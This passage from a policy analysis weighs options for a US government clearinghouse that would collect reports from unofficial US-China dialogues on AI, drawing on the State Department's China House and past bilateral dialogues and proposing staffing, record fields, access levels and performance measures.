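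Too many precautions can leave participants with nothing useful to say. Guest and colleagues suggest considering whether to exclude researchers who work on the most advanced models. Excluding them would reduce the risk of leaks but worsen the shortage of technical experts. If participants must also avoid private meals, clear every statement with a lawyer and stick to published positions, each side could learn as much from reading the other's reports as from meeting.

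If the debrief notes from two successive rounds contain nothing that officials could not have found in print, the convener and the subject lead should ask the participants what they felt unable to say. If they felt unable to discuss a published safety policy or ask about incident procedures, officials can relax the restriction. If the group cannot make progress without discussing how to test a model for biological weapons skills, it should leave the subject to the official talks.

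## Choosing and designing a central clearinghouse

A clearinghouse is one office that collects reports from all the dialogues and passes them to the officials who need them. The convener's note from Singapore, for example, is useful only if the next official who works on incident alerts can find it. It might be in a desk officer's email or a Pentagon file, or nobody in government might have a copy. A clearinghouse can be anything from one person's part-time duty to a staff of dozens, and many governments manage without one.

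### Five arrangements

Most reports from unofficial dialogues now reach government through personal contacts. This is fast and discreet for a retired general, who can call a former colleague on the night of the flight home, but a computer scientist who has never worked in government may have no one to call.

A desk in the lead agency would give that scientist a number to call. One or two Treasury officials could collect reports and pass them to the negotiators, who work in the same building. This would probably work well for economic subjects but less well for military ones, because a group that tests weapons software may not think to report to the Treasury.

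A National Security Council committee could bring all the departments together and settle their disputes. But its members have little time to debrief academics who take part in unofficial dialogues, and the senior staff leave with the president. Their files go to the National Archives, so the next team starts without them.

A separate office would have its own staff and a duty to serve every department. It could cover the most dialogues, but it would put the most sensitive material in one place.

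The government could instead rely on an outside secretariat, such as a university centre, to collect reports and pass on whatever the conveners allow. This arrangement would protect the dialogues' independence and survive an election. But the secretariat would not see the negotiators' classified papers, so it would often have to guess which findings mattered. Its duties could also become unclear. The American Institute in Taiwan, a private non-profit that handles unofficial relations with Taiwan under a State Department contract, has in the past cited its corporate status as a reason not to follow the department's rules.

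| | Coverage | Speed | Memory across administrations | Independence of the dialogues | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contacts only | Poor; depends on who knows whom | Hours, or never | Very weak | High | Small leaks that are hard to trace |
| Desk in the lead agency | Good on the agency's own subjects | Days | Fair, with career staff | Fairly high | Moderate |
| National Security Council committee | Wide in principle, thin in practice | Fast in a crisis, slow otherwise | Weak | Lower, since White House interest can look like direction | Moderate |
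| Separate office | Best | Days, if reports need no clearance | Good, if the office survives | Depends on its rules | Rare leaks, but large ones |
| Outside secretariat | Good for conveners who trust it; poor for official talks | Days to weeks | Good while its funding lasts | Highest | Depends on security outside government |

The workload is too small to justify a big office. If sixteen channels each meet twice a year, and each meeting takes three working days to debrief, record and distribute, the total is 96 days, or less than half of one person's working year. The government needs more than one person only to keep the work going when somebody leaves and to have staff who know something about both China and AI.

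The best choice is therefore a separate office of about three people, housed in the lead agency's building, with a written duty to serve every department. The National Security Council would read its reports and settle disputes. The retired general could still call a friend. If conveners refused to deal with any government office, an outside secretariat would be better than nothing.

### China House

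The State Department tried something similar on a larger scale when it opened the Office of China Coordination, known as China House, on 16 December 2022. According to Politico's *Biden launches ‘China House’ to counter Beijing’s growing clout* (2022), officials presented it as a "central clearinghouse" where people from across the government could share information and shape policy on China. It replaced the department's China desk and had three teams working on relations with Beijing, public messaging, and Chinese activity in the rest of the world.

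Officials told Politico that the old system had shut key people out of policymaking and kept analysis from reaching the embassies and agencies that needed it. A year earlier, the State Department inspector general's *Inspection of the Bureau of East Asian and Pacific Affairs* (2021) reported that colleagues admired the policy papers of the bureau's China desk but thought the desk's workload unsustainable. In the first ninety days of the Biden administration, the bureau prepared for and attended more than a hundred national security meetings on China alone.

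Managers also told the inspectors that temporary staff, who left after a year or less, took their knowledge of the subject with them. The bureau had failed to send eleven categories of records to the department's records centre, including files on meetings between agencies. Its records coordinator had received no training and did not know the rules. A clearinghouse with the same problems could collect debriefs and still be unable to produce them five years later.

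It is hard to say how large China House became, or whether it grew or shrank, because each source counted different kinds of staff. The inspectors described a plan to expand the China desk from 34 people to 39, with four more on loan from other agencies later. The bureau's leaders worried that this would not be enough for the "war room" they wanted. Politico reported 60 to 70 people, including liaisons from other bureaus and people on loan. A 2025 staffing chart shows 42 posts, 25 for civil servants and 17 for diplomats. The department opened China House without new funding. In *Amid Rising Tension with Beijing, US Creates 'China House'* (Lu, 2022), Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that new teams would help more than they hindered if they came with substantially more staff and resources.

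The office's powers were modest. Its first head, Rick Waters, was a deputy assistant secretary who reported to the assistant secretary for East Asia and the deputy secretary of state. Waters could invite the Treasury to share what it knew but could not order it to. Even so, Senator Jim Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, held up the plan for months, and his spokesperson called it a "bureaucratic power grab". Risch relented after the department made several changes and promises, including keeping certain powers from officials the Senate had not confirmed.

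China House also gained a vote on how to spend a fund for countering Chinese influence abroad, and that fund's history is the best available evidence on record-keeping. GAO's *Countering China* (2026), an audit by the congressional watchdog, estimates that the State Department and the foreign aid agency USAID paid for 470 projects from the budgets of 2020 to 2023. The working group that chose the projects did not keep data on them. When the auditors asked for it in November 2024, at least 113 units had to search their files. The full answer took more than five months and still lacked start and end dates for 129 projects. For nearly a third of the approved proposals, officials could not identify the resulting projects.

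China House was only one member of that working group and joined almost three years after the fund began, so it isn't solely to blame. But a clearinghouse would have the same problem if it let each convener keep the only copy of a debrief and asked for it when a negotiation came up. The State Department accepted GAO's recommendations and said that China House was setting up a unit to track the projects, if it could get the resources. GAO lists the recommendations on project data and on assessing results as open.

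China House outlasted the administration that created it. The State Department told Congress in its *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) that it would reorganise more than 300 bureaus and offices and cut up to 3,448 domestic staff, but the plan kept China House and spared the country desks from layoffs. The auditors were still addressing recommendations to China House in June 2026. The Geneva channel, which depended on a few senior people, did not survive the same change of president.

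A government can keep a coordinating office but lose the expertise it relies on. Under the 2025 plan, the State Department was to move coordination on the South China Sea to a new Southeast Asia office, but it then fired its leading experts on the subject. In WBHM's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority*, a fired officer whose office was closed said that "there was no preparation to hand over any of our office duties." The officer had just lost their job and may be biased, but the account is specific.

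None of these documents mentions China House collecting reports from unofficial dialogues on any subject. Politico's description is also a preview by officials who wanted the office to succeed. China House is therefore weak evidence that a coordinating office can relay a scholar's remark to a negotiator, though it is good evidence that such an office can survive a change of party.

China House would also be a poor place for an AI clearinghouse. A Chinese expert who learned that remarks made over lunch were passed to an office that funds projects against Chinese influence would have reason to say less. The departments that matter most to the AI talks are also elsewhere. Before China House opened, Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation told Lu that it should bring together China experts from the Treasury, Commerce and the White House science office, among others.

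### Managing many topics with Beijing

Governments can also coordinate by grouping their official talks. By the later Obama years, the United States and China had about a hundred channels, on subjects from disability rights to nuclear security, according to a 2020 Brookings paper by Ryan Hass. Many belonged to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an annual meeting that the secretaries of state and the Treasury chaired with their Chinese counterparts.

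The State Department's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2012) lists fifty outcomes from the strategic half of the May 2012 round alone. A list like this makes a stalled channel easy to spot. It gave exact dates for talks on the law of the sea (22–23 May) and a city and season for the human rights dialogue, but said a consultation on the Middle East would take place "at a time and place to be decided". A yearly meeting of senior people also gives every smaller group a deadline.

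The same list shows how broad such a structure can become. It covers strategic security and nuclear smuggling, but also clean cookstoves and a Chinese garden at the National Arboretum in Washington. It records what the two governments decided to do next but little of what either had learned, which a clearinghouse needs to know. Hass, who had worked on China in the Obama White House, judged that the dialogues were better at preventing clashes than at producing cooperation, and that senior officials often just recited familiar talking points. In 2017 the Trump administration announced four cabinet-level dialogues to continue the work. By 2020 only a trade dialogue, a working-level military channel and irregular contact between the leaders remained. Hass preferred small meetings on a few priorities to rebuilding the old structure.

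Godek and Elmgren propose something narrower for AI, a Risk and Incident Dialogue with one coordinating group and several subgroups, and lead agencies for each. The American and Chinese governments would introduce it in phases. The format is adapted from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Appointed representatives would lead the dialogue, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, and the subgroups would include technical officials, cyber security specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as autonomous ships. Godek and Elmgren argue that American and Chinese officials can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, stays narrow and offers both sides something they value.

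A clearinghouse could use these subgroups as a distribution list. The Singapore note about escaped agents would go to the Americans working on incident notices, and a disagreement over the word "incident" would go to those working on definitions. Industry members would need separate treatment, since an employee of one AI company should not read what a competitor's scientist heard in Beijing. The proposed structure is for official talks, so the two governments would still need a way to learn from unofficial ones.

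China's best-documented practice is to hold a coordination session before a meeting, as in the old nuclear talks. An American clearinghouse should not copy this, because listeners have reason to discount answers that a delegation agreed on in advance.

### What a hub saves

The usual argument for a central office is that it reduces the number of links between channels. If sixteen channels all exchange news directly with one another, they need 120 links, one for each pair (16 × 15 ÷ 2). If they all report to one office instead, they need only sixteen. For the hundred channels of the Obama years, the figures would be 4,950 and 100.

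The real saving is smaller because most pairs of channels have little to share. People who discuss engineered viruses rarely need to know what was said about chip tariffs. If each channel shares a subject with three others, only 24 pairs (16 × 3 ÷ 2) are useful, and the hub saves eight links rather than 104. The office also has to send the reports out again. If each of the sixteen reports should reach three officials, the staff have 48 deliveries to make.

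A clearinghouse also adds a step at which a report can get lost. In the earlier invented example, each person passed on 80% of what they received, so a report sent through the clearinghouse to the negotiator would arrive 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the time. A participant who already knows the right official would do better to call directly, with an 80% chance of success. The clearinghouse helps participants whose own chance of reaching that official is below 64%, which probably includes most scientists. Using both routes is better than using either alone, because if they fail independently, both fail only 0.2 × 0.36, or about 7%, of the time.

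The calculation also leaves out the advantage that someone who reads all the reports can spot the same Chinese request turning up in several channels.

### A minimal office

The office could consist of a career official in charge, a China specialist who reads Chinese, and a technical specialist on loan from CAISI. A second department, such as State, should keep a complete copy of the records in case the lead agency loses interest or its duties move elsewhere.

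The head needs someone senior to call, but not a grand title. In Nextgov's *Watchdog cites potential improvements for State’s cyber diplomacy office amid agency reorg* (2025), a congressional auditor said it was very important that the leaders of the State Department's cyber bureau had a direct line to the deputy secretary. The bureau's ambassador used to report back what foreign governments had said, and domestic agencies could learn from it. The 2025 reorganisation plan moved the bureau down a level in the department.

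The office also needs proper founding papers. State Department OIG (2024) reported that an anti-corruption coordinator's office, which the secretary of state had announced with some fanfare, had still not met the department's requirements for setting it up. The 2025 plan abolished the coordinator's post. Proper papers do not guarantee that an office will survive, since the same plan closed the office for science and technology cooperation, whose field includes thousands of international agreements (McKenzie, 2025, *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office*). A law gives more protection because a new administration cannot repeal it alone. A House bill in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 5329, would give that protection to a unit of regional China officers inside China House. An AI clearinghouse could begin with a presidential memorandum and seek a law once it had results to show.

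Conveners send the clearinghouse the dates and topics of coming meetings, and afterwards their debrief notes. Officials send it the questions they gave participants and the internal readouts of their own talks. Without those readouts, its staff could not tell whether a remark at an unofficial meeting in Singapore contradicted what a Chinese official said in government talks a week earlier.

**What one record contains.** Each important claim gets its own record, since claims from one meeting can earn different grades. The staff fill it in when the note arrives. For the invented Singapore case it might look like this:

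| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dialogue and date | Track 2 dialogue on advanced AI, Singapore, February 2027 |
| What officials had asked | Would Beijing expect a notice if an AI agent escaped its test environment? |
| Claim | Beijing "would probably accept" notices when an agent reaches somebody else's systems |
| Words to check | *Tongbao*: an urgent call or a later summary? |
| Speaker | A Chinese technical expert with no authority to approve notices |
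| Conditions | US officials may read it; no name or employer |
| Grade and earliest known source | C; the speaker's own opinion |
| Sent to | The official in charge of incident alerts |
| Use | Became a question in the negotiating paper |
| Reply to convener | Sent in March |
| Check again | February 2028, or after any Chinese rule on incidents |

If officials leave the "use" and "reply" fields blank, the staff should telephone and ask.

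**Who may see what.** Most officials need to know only that a meeting took place and whom to ask about it.

| Level | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dialogue, dates, topics, and whether anyone has debriefed the participants | Any official who works on China or AI |
| Reports | Claims without names | The officials who lead on each subject, their specialists, and National Security Council staff |
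| Restricted | Reports that might identify a speaker or reveal an American negotiating position | Named individuals, with a log of each opening |
| Names | The convener's own notes of who said what | Nobody in government, unless the speaker agrees |

The protection in the last row is the most important, because names that never enter the system can't be stolen from it or obtained through a records request. Some conveners won't want every official to see even their list of meetings, and the staff can move those entries to a higher level.

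The convener's note is due two weeks after the participants return. The office should forward it within two working days, without asking any other department to approve the text. A warning of immediate danger goes by telephone the same day. Once a month, the staff write one page on patterns across the dialogues, such as a recurring request or a flat disagreement between two experts. A week before any official meeting, they send the negotiators everything relevant from the past year.

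**What it may not do.** The limits should be in the founding memorandum, where conveners can read them:

The clearinghouse collects, files and forwards reports. It does not approve participants, set agendas, change a convener's wording, demand a speaker's name or carry messages to another government. Reporting is voluntary unless a grant or an official's duties require it. Anyone may still speak directly to the official concerned.

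The State Department has struggled to separate advice from approval. Its regional China officers, diplomats who follow Chinese activity in a region, can help embassies write proposals for the counter-influence fund. The department did not require them to review every proposal because embassies might start to see them as gatekeepers and stop cooperating. GAO thought the department was missing useful advice and recommended that it require and document the reviews. That makes sense when the government is paying for its own projects. But an unofficial dialogue belongs to its convener, so the clearinghouse should give advice only when asked, and keep a record of it so that nobody can later call it an order.

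### Objections

Some former officials expected China House to become a bottleneck. One, former ambassador Dan Baer, warned of "incredible bureaucratic grind" and said that getting departments to clear documents was already onerous. Semafor's *Biden launches China House to compete with Beijing's global influence* contrasts this with the view of Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who said that the State Department's work on China had ballooned and needed better coordination. They could both be right, because the delay Baer described comes mainly from clearance, which a clearinghouse doesn't need if it only forwards other people's reports. But a nervous superior might introduce clearance after the first embarrassing report.

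A central office can also keep too much to itself. During the first Trump administration, the deputy secretary of state was also the special representative for North Korea and handled all the substantive diplomacy. Inspectors found in 2021 that so little information reached the East Asia bureau that one officer there learned of American policy decisions from a foreign diplomat. Another officer said their conversations with think tanks had suffered. The head of a clearinghouse could do similar damage by withholding reports. The open index helps because officials can see that a report exists and ask why they have not received it.

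Political control is harder to prevent. When the CIA created its own China centre, Larry Wortzel, a former military attaché in Beijing, worried that political appointees usually lead such centres and that their ideology might cloud the assessments, according to Breaking Defense's *CIA's new China mission center* (2021). An appointee might suppress a report that Chinese experts were bluffing in order to get a deal, or evidence that they were serious in order to prevent one. This would be more difficult with a career head, a rule against rewriting notes, and conveners' own copies to show what had gone missing. But the White House removed the head of CAISI after four days, and it could also remove the head of the clearinghouse.

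Hass also worries that if a single "czar" ran China policy, Beijing could focus on turning that person into an advocate for Chinese priorities. He would leave coordination to the national security adviser, whose job covers the whole world. A clearinghouse avoids most of this problem if its head has no say over policy and does not meet Chinese officials.

The hardest objection to answer is that participants will stop sharing information. A Chinese expert who assumes that Americans talk to their government may still object to a permanent file. An American convener may be willing to tell one trusted official something they would never send to an office. The staff can offer to debrief such people in conversation and record only that a meeting took place and which official knows about it. That record leaves out detail, and the knowledge may be lost when the official leaves. If notes from an established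 dialogue become vaguer after the office opens, its staff should ask the convener whether the office is the reason.

Finally, one leak from a central clearinghouse could expose every dialogue. Suppose sixteen conveners each have a different contact in government, each contact keeps a separate file, and each file has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, but a typical leak exposes one dialogue. If a single, equally secure office holds all sixteen files, there is only a 2% chance of a leak, which would expose all of them. On average, the same share of reports leaks either way.

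Keeping all the reports in one collection creates additional risks. A foreign intelligence service will try harder to steal it, and a reader with access to every report can compare them. "A technical expert" in Singapore and "a laboratory scientist" in Shanghai may each be anonymous, but comparing the reports could identify the speaker if only one person attended both meetings. The staff should therefore check new descriptions of speakers against old ones and keep restricted reports in a separate system. If they cannot protect the collection that well, they should run only the index and leave the reports where they are.

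### Measuring whether it works

When China House opened, State Department officials told Politico it would succeed if ambassadors could say that they "plug in, access and benefit" from its work every day. Asking the people who use an office is sensible, but this test has no number or date. Officials began designing a way to judge the counter-influence fund's overall results only in 2023, three years after it started, and the framework was still in draft when work stopped in early 2025. To avoid a similar delay, a clearinghouse should choose its measures before the first report arrives. The targets below are suggestions.

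| Measure | How to count it | First-year target |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues debriefed | Meetings with a debrief, divided by all known meetings | 70% |
| Days from meeting to report | Median time until the report reaches the official who leads on the subject | 18 days |
| Replies | Reports that receive an answer within a month | 90% |
| Use | Reports that changed a question, proposal or fallback position | No target; read the examples |
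| Memory | Past questions that a newly arrived official can answer from the files in an hour | Four out of five |
| Trust | Conveners who stop reporting, and why | A telephone call to each |

If the office knows of 32 meetings in a year and debriefs participants from 24, it has covered 75% of them. But that percentage could also rise because the office failed to discover quiet dialogues, since meetings it doesn't know about aren't counted. Once a year, someone outside the office should compare its index with a published survey such as Concordia AI's. The median delay is also misleading if staff leave out reports that never arrived, so those should count as late. The total number of reports is not worth measuring, since anyone can split one note into three.

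The most direct test of a clearinghouse comes after an official meeting. The American delegation lists the Chinese positions that surprised it, and the clearinghouse staff search their records for each one. If an unofficial participant had reported a position months earlier, the staff find out why the negotiators never saw the report. If nobody had reported it, the staff give the next team that travels to Beijing a question to ask about it.
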